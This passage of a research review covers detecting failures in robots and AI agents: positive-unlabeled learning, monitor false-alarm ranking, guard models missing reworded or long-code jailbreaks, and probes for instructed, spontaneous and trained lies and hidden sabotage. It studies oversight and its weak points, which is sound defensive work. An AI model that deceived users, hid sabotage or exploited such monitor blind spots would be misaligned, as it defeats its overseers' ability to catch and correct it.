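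The researchers respond that many successes in these conditions were slow or jerky, and perhaps should count as failures. The novelty also mattered, since the success rate with another control network fell from 82% with familiar towels to 52% with the green one. Still, a monitor that flags every attempt with a green towel can't tell which of those attempts will fail. FIPER's second condition is meant to handle such cases, because a robot that copes with the new towel should still produce consistent plans.

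Some detectors made the opposite error and missed failures when Huang and colleagues froze the surgical robot's camera, so that it kept repeating an old image. Each image looked normal. In ten runs that failed this way, FAIL-Detect's score caught one failure with the wrist camera and none with the fixed one, and neither of FIPER's scores caught any. FoMo-FD caught nine with the wrist camera and all ten with the fixed one, because the picture didn't change while the arm was receiving commands to move. Without the commands as input, it caught only two with either camera.

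Huang and colleagues point out that a simple check for repeated images would also detect a frozen camera. Other failures that look ordinary are harder to check for. The command that deletes a branch on a remote server is the same whether the branch is abandoned or holds the only copy of someone's work. If a coding agent deletes branches every day, a detector trained on its normal behavior will learn that deleting branches is normal.

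### What a few labeled failures can fix

Labeled failures help little with the green towel, because the detector classifies too narrow a range of runs as normal, and widening that range requires more successful runs. Xu and colleagues got better results when they reset the thresholds using 17 to 20 successful runs with the new towels, which took staff time but required no failures.

When a failure looks ordinary, labels help if the detector's input contains something that distinguishes it from normal behavior. Suppose the coding agent's log records whether anyone else has worked on a branch. Nothing in a one-class detector's training would make it give that detail much weight. With a few labeled deletions of shared branches, Deep SAD would push such cases away from the center, which would give the detail more weight. But labels can't help a monitor that receives one image at a time recognize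 a frozen camera, because the frozen image is identical to a normal one. The commands fixed that problem without any labels.

A few failures also help in choosing between detectors, even if none are used in training. One recorded camera freeze would probably have been enough to show that monitors based on single images miss such freezes. Ruff and colleagues recommend always including labeled cases in training when some are available. Their experiments support this, though the clothing results suggest that the benefit can be close to zero when normal behavior is uniform.

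One-class learning also assumes that the "normal" data are normal. This assumption is reasonable for a robot's demonstrations, because people produced them on purpose and can discard the bad ones. It is less safe for an agent's log, which nobody has read in full. When Ruff and colleagues mixed unlabeled anomalies into the training data, every method they tested got worse. A few unnoticed failures in a million actions would hardly move the center, but if an agent regularly does something dangerous that nobody has noticed, the detector will learn it as normal.

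## What can be learned when most of the record is unlabeled?

An agent's log usually contains a few known failures and many runs that nobody checked. Suppose users have reported 20 of a coding agent's 10,000 runs as failures. Most of the other 9,980 are probably safe, but some contain failures that nobody noticed. *Positive-unlabeled learning*, or PU learning, trains a classifier on data like this, where some examples of one class (the "positive" class, here failures) are labeled and the rest of the data is an unlabeled mixture of both classes.

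The simplest approach is to treat all 9,980 unlabeled runs as safe. Suppose the agent leaks a password in four similar runs and a user reports one of them. The training data then contain one leak marked as a failure and three marked as safe, so a classifier that fits these labels well gives every leak a score of about 25%. With the usual cutoff of 50%, it classifies them all as safe. Adding more of the log doesn't help, because the new runs contain unreported leaks in the same proportion.

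*Positive-Unlabeled Diffusion Models for Preventing Sensitive Data Generation* (Takahashi, Iwata and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem in image generators. Sensitive images in the unlabeled training data weaken the effect of the labeled examples that show the model what to avoid. In one demonstration, odd digits stood in for sensitive images and made up 10% of the unlabeled data. A generator trained in the standard way produced odd digits, while one trained with a positive-unlabeled method produced only even ones.

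### From reported failures to all failures

Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, showed that the simple approach needs only a small correction if the reported failures are a random sample of all failures. Let $y=1$ if a run is a failure and $s=1$ if somebody has labeled it as one. Assume that every failure has the same chance $c$ of getting a label, whatever it looks like. For a run with features $x$,

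$$p(s=1\mid x) = p(y=1\mid x)\;p(s=1\mid y=1,x) = c\;p(y=1\mid x)$$

The first step holds because only failures get labels, and the second follows from the assumption. A classifier trained to separate labeled runs from unlabeled ones estimates the left-hand side, so dividing its score by $c$ gives the probability of failure. In the password example, $c$ is 0.25, so the score of 25% becomes a 100% probability of failure.

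Dividing every score by the same number doesn't change their order. A company that only wants to review its riskiest runs first can therefore ignore $c$. For most other purposes $c$ matters a lot:

| | $c = 0.25$ | $c = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Failures among the 10,000 runs | 80 | 40 |
| Failures still hidden | 60 | 20 |
| Score that corresponds to a 50% chance of failure | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| Chance that an unlabeled run with a score of 0.1 is a failure | 33% | 11% |

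The last row uses another of Elkan and Noto's formulas. If $g$ is the classifier's score, an unlabeled run is a failure with probability

$$\frac{1-c}{c}\cdot\frac{g}{1-g}$$

They use these probabilities as weights to train a second classifier. With $c=0.25$, the run in the last row appears in the training data twice, once as a failure with weight 0.33 and once as a safe run with weight 0.67.

To estimate $c$, Elkan and Noto average the classifier's scores on labeled failures held out of training. A run's score should equal $c$ if its features leave no doubt that it is a failure, but often they do leave doubt. Suppose $c$ is actually 0.5, and the reported failures look so much like safe runs that even a perfect classifier would give each only a 50% chance of being a failure. Their scores then average 0.25, and the company expects 60 hidden failures when there are 20.

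The method worked well on a database of proteins, with 2,453 labeled positives and another 348 positives hidden among 4,906 unlabeled records. The weighting method reached an F1 score of 0.942, compared with 0.947 for a classifier trained on all the true labels, and the estimates of $c$ were within 0.15% of the true value. These conditions were much easier than those in a safety log, though, because about 88% of the positives had labels and positives made up 38% of all the records.

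### Measuring error without confirmed safe runs

Many later methods put the correction into the quantity that training minimizes. Let $\pi$ be the base rate of failures. If the company had confirmed examples of both classes, it could minimize the average loss

$$R = \pi R^{+}_{\text{fail}} + (1-\pi)R^{-}_{\text{safe}}$$

where $R^{+}$ is the loss when the right answer is "failure" and $R^{-}$ is the loss when it is "safe". The company has no confirmed safe runs for the second term. But the whole record is a mixture of failures and safe runs, so it can compute the loss as if every run were safe and then subtract the part that comes from failures:

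$$(1-\pi)R^{-}_{\text{safe}} = R^{-}_{\text{all}} - \pi R^{-}_{\text{fail}}$$

Substituting this gives the *unbiased PU risk*:

$$R = \pi R^{+}_{\text{fail}} + R^{-}_{\text{all}} - \pi R^{-}_{\text{fail}}$$

The labeled failures supply both terms marked "fail". For a fixed classifier, the estimate is right on average if those failures are a random sample and $\pi$ is known.

Kiryo, Niu and colleagues (2017), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator*, show that this estimate breaks down with flexible neural networks, because training can push it below zero even though no real loss can be negative. Suppose the 10,000 runs contain 80 failures, so $\pi$ is 0.008, and the loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. A perfect classifier flags all 80. If we treat every run as safe, those flags count as 80 mistakes, giving an average loss of 80/10,000, or 0.008. Subtracting $\pi\times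 1$ leaves an estimated loss of zero, which is correct.

A network that has memorized the 20 labeled failures and classifies everything else as safe misses 60 failures, so its true loss is 0.006. Its flags add only 20/10,000, or 0.002, to the estimated loss, and subtracting 0.008 gives an estimate of −0.006. Training therefore favors this network over the perfect one. The subtraction is valid only if the network flags hidden failures as often as labeled ones, and this network flags none of the hidden ones. If the loss has no upper limit, the network can keep lowering the estimate by giving the memorized failures more and more extreme scores.

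The *non-negative PU risk* stops the estimate for safe runs at zero:

$$\tilde{R} = \pi R^{+}_{\text{fail}} + \max\{0,\; R^{-}_{\text{all}} - \pi R^{-}_{\text{fail}}\}$$

This removes the reward for memorizing, but both classifiers in the example now have an estimated loss of zero. Kiryo and colleagues' training procedure therefore also adjusts the network to raise the difference when it becomes negative on a batch of data.

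The researchers tested the correction on four datasets, with 1,000 labeled positives in each. The uncorrected method overfitted on all four, and the correction fixed this. On three of them, the corrected method also did better than ordinary training with a limited number of confirmed negatives. But positives made up 40 to 50% of the data, and the researchers gave the method the true value of $\pi$. When they tried values up to 20% too high or too low, the low values hurt performance more. A company that can't tell whether $c$ is 0.25 or 0.5 is uncertain about $\pi$ by a factor of two. *Focused PU learning from imbalanced data* (2026) derives another non-negative estimate for imbalanced data in which some hidden positives are hard to separate from negatives.

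### Learning from successes

In robotics, the labeled class is often success, because people can demonstrate a task but nobody has sorted the robot's own attempts. Xu and Denil (2019), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, apply PU learning to adversarial imitation, in which a classifier learns to tell an expert's behavior from the agent's and the agent receives reward for behavior that looks like the expert's. The classifier normally treats all of the agent's attempts as negatives, which is reasonable while the agent keeps failing. Once the agent starts to succeed, the classifier has to separate the expert's successes from the agent's, so it relies on irrelevant details such as the lighting, and the agent receives little reward for good behavior.

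Xu and Denil treat the agent's attempts as an unlabeled mixture of successes and failures and train the classifier with the non-negative risk. They report that this method outperformed a strong version of adversarial imitation by a large margin in experiments including two robot tasks with camera images.

They also use PU learning to identify where a reward model can be trusted. A model trained on a few labeled states may badly overestimate the reward in other states, and the agent is then drawn to them. A second classifier learns which states are familiar, with the labeled states as positives and the agent's experience as the unlabeled mixture. If it scores a state at 0.5 or below, the agent gets zero reward there. This works because the method assumes that rewards are never negative, so zero is the lowest possible reward. With a danger score, zero would mean "safe", so a safety critic would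 have to treat unfamiliar states as dangerous.

*Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* (2020) applies the same formula to recorded robot data and sets the share of successes to 0.5. This rough guess may be tolerable when successes are common. If the positives were failures that occur once in 10,000 runs, it would be 5,000 times too high.

### Reported failures are usually the conspicuous ones

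Reported failures are unlikely to be a random sample of all failures, because a user whose database disappears will probably complain within the hour, while a leaked password may never be discovered. Suppose the 80 failures are 40 deletions and 40 leaks, and users report half of the deletions and none of the leaks. The true value of $c$ is 20/80, or 0.25. But all the labeled failures are deletions, and a good classifier gives deletions a score of 0.5. Elkan and Noto's estimate of $c$ is then 0.5, which implies 20 hidden failures. This accounts for the 20 unreported deletions but misses all 40 leaks.

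The general form of the equation replaces $c$ with a chance of labeling that depends on the features:

$$p(s=1\mid x) = e(x)\;p(y=1\mid x)$$

*Learning from biased positive-unlabeled data via threshold calibration* calls $e(x)$ the *propensity score*. It argues that current methods either require an estimate of this score for each case or make overly restrictive assumptions about how labels arise, and it proposes a more general assumption. For the leaks, however, $e(x)$ is zero. The classifier's score is also zero, and dividing it by $e(x)$ cannot recover the probability of failure, because the labels would be the same if those 40 runs were safe.

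The missing information has to come from another source, such as a scan for passwords in outgoing messages or an audit of randomly chosen runs. A small audit may leave the number of hidden failures uncertain. Engineers who read 500 of the unlabeled runs should find about three failures if 60 are hidden and about one if 20 are hidden. Even with 60 hidden, they have a 5% chance of finding none.

Newer PU methods can be more convenient without solving this problem. *In-Context Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Liu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) trained a network on artificial datasets. Given a new set of labeled and unlabeled cases, the network estimates the probability that each unlabeled case is positive, without further training. On 20 test datasets, it had a higher average AUROC and accuracy than four standard PU methods. But the artificial datasets were also built on the assumption that labeled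 and unlabeled positives look alike.

### When the monitor decides which runs get labels

*Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (Yan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) treats safe behavior as the positive class. A company can easily collect some runs that its monitor accepted and a person confirmed as safe. It also has many alarms, some of them false, and limited time to review them. The aim is to rank the alarms so that reviewers see the likely false ones first.

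The October 2026 study tested monitors for language-model agents in four combinations of monitor and benchmark. In each combination, between 39.4% and 57.9% of the alarms were false, for a total of 239 out of 510. The share would be higher in ordinary use, where unsafe runs are rarer. The monitors' risk scores barely helped in finding the false alarms. Of the 27 alarms in the lowest-scoring 5%, 12 were false, and a random 27 would include about 13 false ones.

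Standard positive-unlabeled (PU) learning fails here because the monitor's decisions determine which safe runs can get a label. Only runs the monitor accepted are labeled safe, but reviewers want to find the safe runs it flagged. Those runs have a propensity score (the chance of getting a label) of zero. Suppose a monitor flags every command that deletes a file. None of the labeled safe runs contains a deletion, so a PU classifier repeats the monitor's mistake of treating all deletions as unsafe.

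Yan and colleagues start with 40 confirmed safe runs per combination and a set of unlabeled alarms. Their method works in four steps:

1. A classifier learns to separate the safe runs from the alarms. Its boundary shows what the monitor tends to flag, not what is unsafe. The method then shifts the internal representations of the safe runs toward this boundary, so that they look more like runs the monitor might have flagged. It relies less on shifts that seem doubtful.
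2. Training normally pushes every alarm below the safe runs in the ranking. The method weakens this push for alarms that could plausibly be false.
3. Separately trained models rank the alarms differently, so the method trains three of them and then teaches a final model their median ranking.
4. The method adjusts that ranking using groups of similar safe runs and the relations between alarms.

The table compares the result with other ways of ranking the same alarms. *Average precision* summarizes how pure the top of the ranking is across all possible cutoffs. A random order would score about 0.49 here.

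| Ranking | Average precision | False alarms among the first 27 |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor's own score | 0.534 | 12 |
| A standard correction for uneven labeling | 0.541 | 12 |
| A one-class method trained on the 40 safe runs | 0.577 | 14 |
| A small language model asked to judge each run again | 0.578 | 18 |
| The best earlier PU method | 0.592 | 17 |
| Yan and colleagues' method | 0.644 | 22.67 |

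Averaged over three training runs, the new method found 33.3% more false alarms than the best earlier PU method at this budget. The one-class method did better than six of the eight earlier PU methods, which suggests that most of them learned little from the unlabeled alarms. The steps that deal directly with the monitor's selection account for only part of the improvement. They raised average precision by 0.019, while the median ranking added 0.016 and the final adjustment added 0.025.

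The comparison may also have put the earlier methods at a disadvantage. Several of them need an estimate of how common positives are among the unlabeled cases. The study's estimates ranged from 1% to 2.4%, while the true share among the test alarms was at least 39%. Trying other values changed the results only modestly, but all of those values were below 20%.

A larger test contained 4,054 alarms, of which 638 were false. Among the 5% that the new method ranked as most likely to be false, 94 were false, compared with 66 for the best earlier method. More than half of those 200 or so alarms were still genuine, so a company that dismissed them automatically would discard about a hundred real warnings. Yan and colleagues use the ranking only to set the order of review and leave every alarm in force.

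### Asking reviewers who may miss failures

A reviewer who finds nothing wrong with a run may have missed the problem, but active learning usually assumes that reviewers label every case correctly. *Active learning from positive and unlabeled examples* (Mansouri, Zilles and Ben-David, 2026) mathematically analyzes the case where reviewers can miss failures. If the algorithm chooses a run that failed, the reviewer recognizes the failure with probability $\omega$. If the reviewer doesn't recognize a failure, the algorithm receives no answer, which could mean either that the run is safe or that the reviewer missed something.

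The algorithm keeps a set of candidate classifiers and asks only about cases on which they disagree. When a reviewer confirms a failure, the algorithm discards every candidate that called the case safe. An unanswered query eliminates nothing, so a classifier that flags everything would never be discarded. If the base rate is known, the algorithm can avoid this problem by dropping classifiers that flag too large a share of the log at the start. The remaining disagreements then contain enough failures to make the queries worthwhile.

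If the base rate is unknown, few confirmed failures could mean that failures are rare or that reviewers miss most of them. The algorithm first estimates $\omega$ by asking about cases that all the remaining candidates consider failures. The limit that Mansouri and colleagues prove on the number of queries for this step grows in proportion to

$$\frac{1}{\pi^2\,\omega}$$

apart from factors that depend on the classifiers and a logarithm of the base rate. If reviewers recognize half as many failures, the limit doubles. The factor $1/\pi^2$ is about 16,000 when 80 runs in 10,000 are failures, and 100 million when one run in 10,000 is. These numbers are upper limits, so a better algorithm or analysis might need far fewer queries.

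The theory assumes that one of the candidates is perfect and that reviewers are equally likely to recognize every failure. The second is the random labeling assumption again, and reviewers probably violate it by missing subtle leaks more often than deletions. The paper contains no experiments.

### Comparing PU methods fairly

Published results for PU methods are often hard to compare. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms*, point out that many researchers choose their methods' settings using validation data that include confirmed negatives. Developers who have only positive and unlabeled cases can't do this, and if they had some confirmed negatives, they could use them for ordinary training.

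Their other criticism concerns where the unlabeled data come from. The unbiased PU risk requires $R^{-}_{\text{all}}$ to cover a representative sample of the whole record. In a log, the labeled failures are removed from the record, so the remaining runs contain too few failures. In the example with 80 failures, removing the 20 labeled ones leaves 60 among 9,980 runs, or 0.6% instead of 0.8%. The estimated risk of the perfect classifier then falls from zero to −0.002, and the non-negative procedure would treat this as overfitting and push the classifier to flag more runs. Putting the labeled failures back when computing $R^{-}_{\text{all}}$ corrects this.

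Wang and colleagues compared 17 PU methods on four datasets. On one image task, this remedy raised the accuracy of the unbiased method from 80% to 86% and that of the non-negative method from 82% to 86%, close to the best result of 87%. No method was best in every comparison, and some early, simple ones did well. About half of the cases in the image tasks were positive, so the results may not apply to rare failures.

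To choose settings without confirmed negatives, Wang and colleagues recommend measures such as a *proxy AUROC*, which is the chance that a labeled positive scores higher than an unlabeled case. If labeling is random and a share $\bar{\pi}$ of the unlabeled cases are positive, its expected value is

$$(1-\bar{\pi})\,\text{AUROC} + \tfrac{1}{2}\bar{\pi}$$

because a labeled positive beats a hidden one half the time. A higher proxy therefore means a higher true AUROC on average, and when failures are rare the two are almost equal. With 60 hidden failures in 9,980 runs, a true AUROC of 0.90 gives a proxy of about 0.898. If users report only deletions, though, the proxy measures only how well the classifier ranks deletions, and a classifier that misses every leak can still get a nearly perfect score.

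## Do these detectors catch kinds of failure they were never shown?

If users report deletions but never password leaks, then leaks are a *novel failure type* for a detector trained on those reports, meaning a kind of failure with no example in the training data. Whether the detector catches leaks depends mostly on what they have in common with deletions.

### A classifier with two measurements

Suppose a monitor takes only two measurements of each action by a coding agent. The first, $x$, is how much data the action removes from the company's servers (negative if it adds data). The second, $y$, is how much data it sends outside the company (negative if it downloads data). Ordinary actions lie near (0, 0), and all the labeled failures are mass deletions near (4, 0). A logistic regression trained on these cases might put the log-odds of failure at $2(x-2)$, which makes its estimate of the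 risk

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-2(x-2)}}$$

The formula ignores $y$ because ordinary actions and mass deletions don't differ in it.

| Action | Position | Classifier's risk estimate | Distance from (0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary action | (0, 0) | 1.8% | 0 |
| Mass deletion, the known failure | (4, 0) | 98.2% | 4 |
| Data leak, a new failure | (0, 4) | 1.8% | 4 |
| Filling the disk until the server crashes, a new failure | (−4, 0) | 0.0006% | 4 |
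| Large harmless download | (0, −4) | 1.8% | 4 |

The leak gets the same estimate as an ordinary action. Filling the disk gets an estimate of about 6 in a million, roughly 3,000 times lower than an ordinary action's, because it resembles a deletion even less than an ordinary action does. More labeled deletions wouldn't change either result. A detector that measures distance from normal, as one-class methods do, flags both new failures, but it also flags the harmless download.

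Now suppose that each group of actions is spread around its center with a standard deviation of 1 in both directions, and that both detectors wrongly flag 1% of ordinary actions. The classifier catches 95% of the deletions, 1% of the leaks and practically none of the actions that fill the disk. The distance detector catches about 87% of each kind of failure.

*Understanding the Effect of Bias in Deep Anomaly Detection* (Ye, Chen and Zheng, 2021) calls such a difference in recall at the same false-alarm rate the *relative scoring bias*. In the example, using the labels raises recall by 8 percentage points on deletions and lowers it by 86 on leaks. Ye and colleagues compared detectors trained only on normal data with versions also trained on labeled anomalies, using images of clothing, satellite data and records of radio-spectrum misuse. The labels improved detection of some kinds of anomaly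 and worsened it for others. The tests included Deep SAD, so its way of using labeled failures probably doesn't remove the problem.

An experiment in *Reimagining Anomalies* (2024) shows how large the loss can be. Red digits and ones of any color were normal, and everything else was an anomaly. A classifier whose only training examples of anomalies were blue had an AUROC of 0.75 across all anomalies. A version that didn't depend on those labels and used unrelated images as its examples of anomalies reached 0.98.

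Real failures often overlap more than the ones in the table. If leaks also removed some data and lay near (3, 4), the classifier would put their risk at 88% without training on any leaks. The review *Deep Learning for Anomaly Detection* (2020) cites several studies in which detectors learned to recognize kinds of anomalies they hadn't been trained on. The activations of large pretrained models might already represent something that deletions and leaks share, such as acting without permission, which would help a detector trained on one recognize the other.

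### Four ways a failure can be new

Suppose the labeled failures all show a coding agent deleting branches on a remote server. A later failure could differ from them in several ways:

- **New wording:** the agent deletes the branches with a script named "tidy-up" instead of the usual command.
- **New format:** the deletion is one line in a long log of several agents working together.
- **New domain:** an agent at a hospital deletes patients' appointments.
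- **New mechanism of harm:** the agent posts a password on a public page.

Researchers often call failures with new wordings, formats, domains or mechanisms "out-of-distribution", but developers can prepare for some of these much more easily than others. A language model can rewrite a known failure in thousands of new wordings and formats. Preparing for a new domain requires some knowledge of where people will use the system, and preparing for a new mechanism requires somebody to think of it first. Most of the published evidence is about wording and format. For example, Peng and colleagues trained their guard on variants of single jailbreaks, then tested it on altered versions of the same methods.

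### Why one guard fell from 91% to 34%

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten publicly available guard models on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the best score on the public prompts, classifying 91.0% correctly, but it classified only 33.8% of the new prompts correctly. Most of the new prompts placed a harmful aim in a professional setting, such as research or corporate security, so they differed from the public prompts mainly in wording.

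The two sets also differ in their share of harmless prompts, which made up 500 of the 1,300 public prompts but only 10 of the new ones. A guard that lets nearly everything through therefore scores much better on the public set, whether or not the new attacks are harder to detect. Young's overall accuracy figures for harmful and harmless prompts make it possible to work out roughly how many harmful prompts each guard caught in each set:

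| Guard | Accuracy, public prompts | Accuracy, new prompts | Harmful prompts caught, public | Harmful prompts caught, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 83–84% | 37–44% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 50–51% | 46–53% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

The drop is real for the two best guards. LlamaGuard-3-8B's accuracy fell by 26 points, but it caught about a fifth of the harmful prompts in each set. Young names Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B as the guard that generalizes best. It caught more of the new attacks than Qwen3Guard, but it also blocked about a third of all harmless prompts.

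Qwen3Guard may have done so well on the public prompts because its training data included them or close copies. Young considers this possible but says nobody can prove it from these results. The new prompts may also just be harder. In one, a person claiming to work for a vendor asks how to access the company's vendor database. In another, the user asks which security mechanisms protect against social engineering. An honest employee could ask either question, and a guard given only that message has little evidence of the sender's intent. Young also acknowledges a possible bias toward attack styles that seemed likely to succeed.

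The results on public prompts give some support to difficulty as an explanation. Averaged over all the guards, the error rate was 9% to 28% on the blunt requests in JailbreakBench, a standard public test, but 57% on jailbreaks that people had posted online. Both sets had been public for some time, so being public didn't by itself make a prompt easy. Testing Qwen3Guard on new blunt prompts would separate the explanations better. If it caught them, leaked benchmarks would be an unlikely cause of the drop.

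Holding out whole datasets gives a broader test. *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) tests probes for malicious prompts on each of 13 datasets after training them on the other 12. The paper cites earlier work in which AUROC was 8 to 16 points lower with this procedure than on unused examples from the training datasets. That loss is serious, but the detectors kept much of their ability. A held-out dataset can still contain familiar attacks, so this procedure doesn't guarantee a test on a new attack mechanism.

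David and Fomin recovered some of the loss by adding an instruction after the user's message telling the model to classify the input. This raised AUROC by up to about 4 points on average, with the largest gain where the probe had been weakest. Asking for an unexplained label of "A" or "B" improved the ranking about as much as asking for "malicious" or "benign", so the benefit came mostly from making the model classify. A developer can do this without knowing what the next attack will look like.

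### The same attack in a new format

The Gemini probes for cyberattack requests failed badly when a short attack appeared inside a huge amount of code. Kramár and colleagues also tested other changes, all within the same domain. The table shows the share of attacks that three kinds of probe missed. The attention probe learns which tokens to weight most heavily, and the window probe also does this but takes the highest score from any ten consecutive tokens.

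| Attacks | Similar attacks in training? | Averaging probe | Attention probe | Window probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short requests | Yes | 14% | 10% | 9% |
| Requests inside or next to long code | No | 99% | 88% | 3% |
| Requests with known jailbreaks applied | No | 70% | 2% | 2% |
| Requests rewritten as stories | No | 48% | 43% | 42% |
| Conversations that turn malicious over several messages | Yes | 63% | 36% | 26% |

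The window fixed the failures on long prompts but barely improved detection of requests rewritten as stories. The window probe also missed a quarter of the malicious conversations, even though its training data included similar attacks. Adding long prompts to the attention probe's training data reduced its misses on long attacks from 88% to 1.3%, so either a different architecture or different data could fix the failures on long prompts.

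Some other designs caught every long attack but were useless in practice. One that used the highest-scoring single tokens flagged 82% of ordinary long prompts. A new format can therefore cause many false alarms as easily as missed attacks.

*UNIGUARD* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) prepared a guard for new formats by training it on the same examples in several formats. A language model rewrote 1,000 public examples, some safe and some unsafe, as conversations, records of an agent's work and records of several agents working together. Training then made the guard's internal representations of each example's versions more similar. This should make the guard rely on what the versions have in common, which is the harm itself.

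The resulting guard has only 0.6 billion parameters. Its F1 score was 57 points higher than that of the model it started from on agent records with an unfamiliar layout, and 61 and 18 points higher on two tests in which it had to apply rules supplied with the input. Its scores on ordinary prompts and responses hardly changed.

These gains are large partly because the original guard did badly. A guard that rarely flags anything in an unfamiliar format has a very low F1 score, which it can raise a lot just by flagging more. The training data also contained agent records, so only their layout was new in the test. Still, 1,000 cases are few, and the method only requires presenting the kinds of failure a developer already has in new ways.

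### Naming a harm instead of showing it

A developer who can describe a new kind of harm but has no examples of it can put the description in the guard's instructions. *RSafe* (Zheng, Ji and colleagues, 2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to read a list of forbidden categories, reason about whether a text violates any of them and then give a verdict. The training used about 10,000 public examples and rewarded the model for a correct verdict in the right format, but didn't grade its reasoning.

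RSafe is meant to avoid failures like one described in its paper, in which a person asks how to live secretly in an abandoned ski lodge without paying rent. ShieldGemma, a guard trained on four categories, including harassment and hate speech, let the request through because none of its categories covered it. With RSafe, a user could add a category for planning crimes without retraining the guard.

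Zheng and colleagues tested RSafe on WildGuardTest, a dataset they had left out of training. With its usual list of categories, RSafe reached an F1 score of 0.772, the same as LlamaGuard. With the dataset's own list, its score rose to 0.823. On the prompts designed to evade guards, RSafe's score rose from 0.668 to 0.717, while LlamaGuard scored 0.609.

So reasoning alone gave no overall advantage over LlamaGuard, and the improvement came from telling RSafe what to look for. Zheng and colleagues don't report how the other guards perform with the same list. RSafe had also been trained on 18 categories from widely used benchmarks, so its training probably covered many of the harms in the test. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on users being able to state what they want to block. It can help with a mechanism of harm that has never been observed, but only if somebody has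 thought of it.

### Lies that nobody asked for

Sometimes a new failure has the same domain and format as the labeled ones but a different cause. Researchers usually get labeled lies by telling a model to lie. Lies a model tells without being asked are more worrying, and they may look different in its activations.

*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) trained probes on pairs of truthful and deceptive answers to the same questions and measured how often a probe scored the deceptive answer higher. The probes were nearly perfect on lies that two Llama models were instructed to tell, but did little or no better than guessing on lies the models told spontaneously.

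The sample of spontaneous lies was small, and some of the labels are debatable. In one example, a religious leader asks an AI that manages donation shipments how safe they are, after an internal audit has found that explosives got through its checks. Both the "truthful" and the "deceptive" answer praise the system's record, then admit that the explosives got through undetected. The probe scored both answers 0.09, which seems fair. The poor result therefore reflects the lies being subtle or doubtful as well as being unprompted.

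*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) tested whether probes trained on instructed lies detect spontaneous ones, and the reverse, in one Llama model with 70 billion parameters. To produce spontaneous lies, Luikham created situations that gave the model a reason to mislead the user, then had another model label the answers. A probe trained on instructed lies reached an AUROC of 0.918 on spontaneous lies, compared with 0.981 for one trained on spontaneous lies. A probe trained on spontaneous lies reached 0.999 on instructed ones.

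The 0.918 is probably somewhat optimistic, because it comes from the combination of token positions that worked best on the spontaneous lies, which a developer without any spontaneous lies couldn't choose. Training on instructed lies didn't transfer when the probe also had to distinguish fabrications from omissions: the probe correctly identified only 16% of the spontaneous fabrications. Even so, the results suggest that a few spontaneous lies may be more useful as training data than many instructed ones. Luikham suggests that spontaneous lies leave subtler traces, so a probe that can find those also finds the obvious ones.

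In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested lies from a third source, training. They trained 13 models to keep a secret and deny it when asked. One model, for instance, believes the user is female and uses feminine word forms when translating the user's sentences into French, but says it doesn't know the user's gender. A statement is a lie only if the model believes the opposite, so they kept only answers where the model mentioned the secret in its written reasoning. They found little evidence that seven earlier families of models trained to deceive believed the opposite of what they said, so earlier failures to detect those models' lies are hard to interpret.

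The table gives median scores for three detectors. Across 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, all three tended to do better on instructed lies when the model was more capable.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, instructed lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, instructed lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe that reads the answer | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
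| Probe that reads the reply to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Classifier that uses replies to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The improvement with capability is encouraging, and the test differed somewhat from training. For example, the "did you lie?" probe was trained on questions about which country a city is in and tested on general trivia with 64 different prompts that encouraged lying. But a prompt caused the lying in both cases, so the trend may not extend to lies that a model was trained to tell or tells spontaneously.

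The balanced accuracies on trained lies make the detectors look worse than they are. The first probe classified the answers barely better than chance, but its AUROC of 0.75 shows that it tended to give lies higher scores. Much of the loss in accuracy came from the alarm threshold, which Cooney and colleagues set so that 1% of ordinary answers would exceed it.

To find out what caused the drop, the researchers also gave ordinary models the same secrets in their instructions instead of through training. The "did you lie?" probe did well on these models, with a balanced accuracy of 0.85, so the training itself seems to have caused that probe's drop. The other two detectors did poorly even when the secret came from instructions. They seem to have trouble with lies that hide something about the model instead of misstating a fact. A language model that read the written reasoning did best on the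 trained lies, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but partly because the researchers had selected lies that were visible in that reasoning.

### Detecting sabotage by asking about it

The makeup of the training data may matter more than the design of the probe. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compares eight earlier probes, all linear, and identifies their training data as the biggest difference between them. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) took this idea much further in *Telling FIBS* with a dataset, FIBS, of 163,016 conversations from 28 sources. Half of the conversations contain a statement that the model should know is false. About three quarters of the conversations came from existing datasets, with an added question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and a true or false reply.

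They tested probes trained on FIBS on an AI agent working through ordinary computing tasks. In some runs, the agent's instructions also included a harmful side task that it had to hide from the user. After each step, the researchers inserted the question "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for the replies "No" and "Yes". If the agent has just done something harmful, "No" is a lie, so a probe trained on false answers can be used to check for sabotage, which it was not trained on.

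The strongest probes had an AUROC of 0.987 on one set of tasks and 0.980 on another. The best language models that monitored the agents' actions without seeing their reasoning scored 0.977 and 0.976, at much higher cost. The difference was larger at a false-alarm rate of 1%. With the largest Qwen agent, the best probe flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after the sabotage began than a monitor based on Kimi K3 did.

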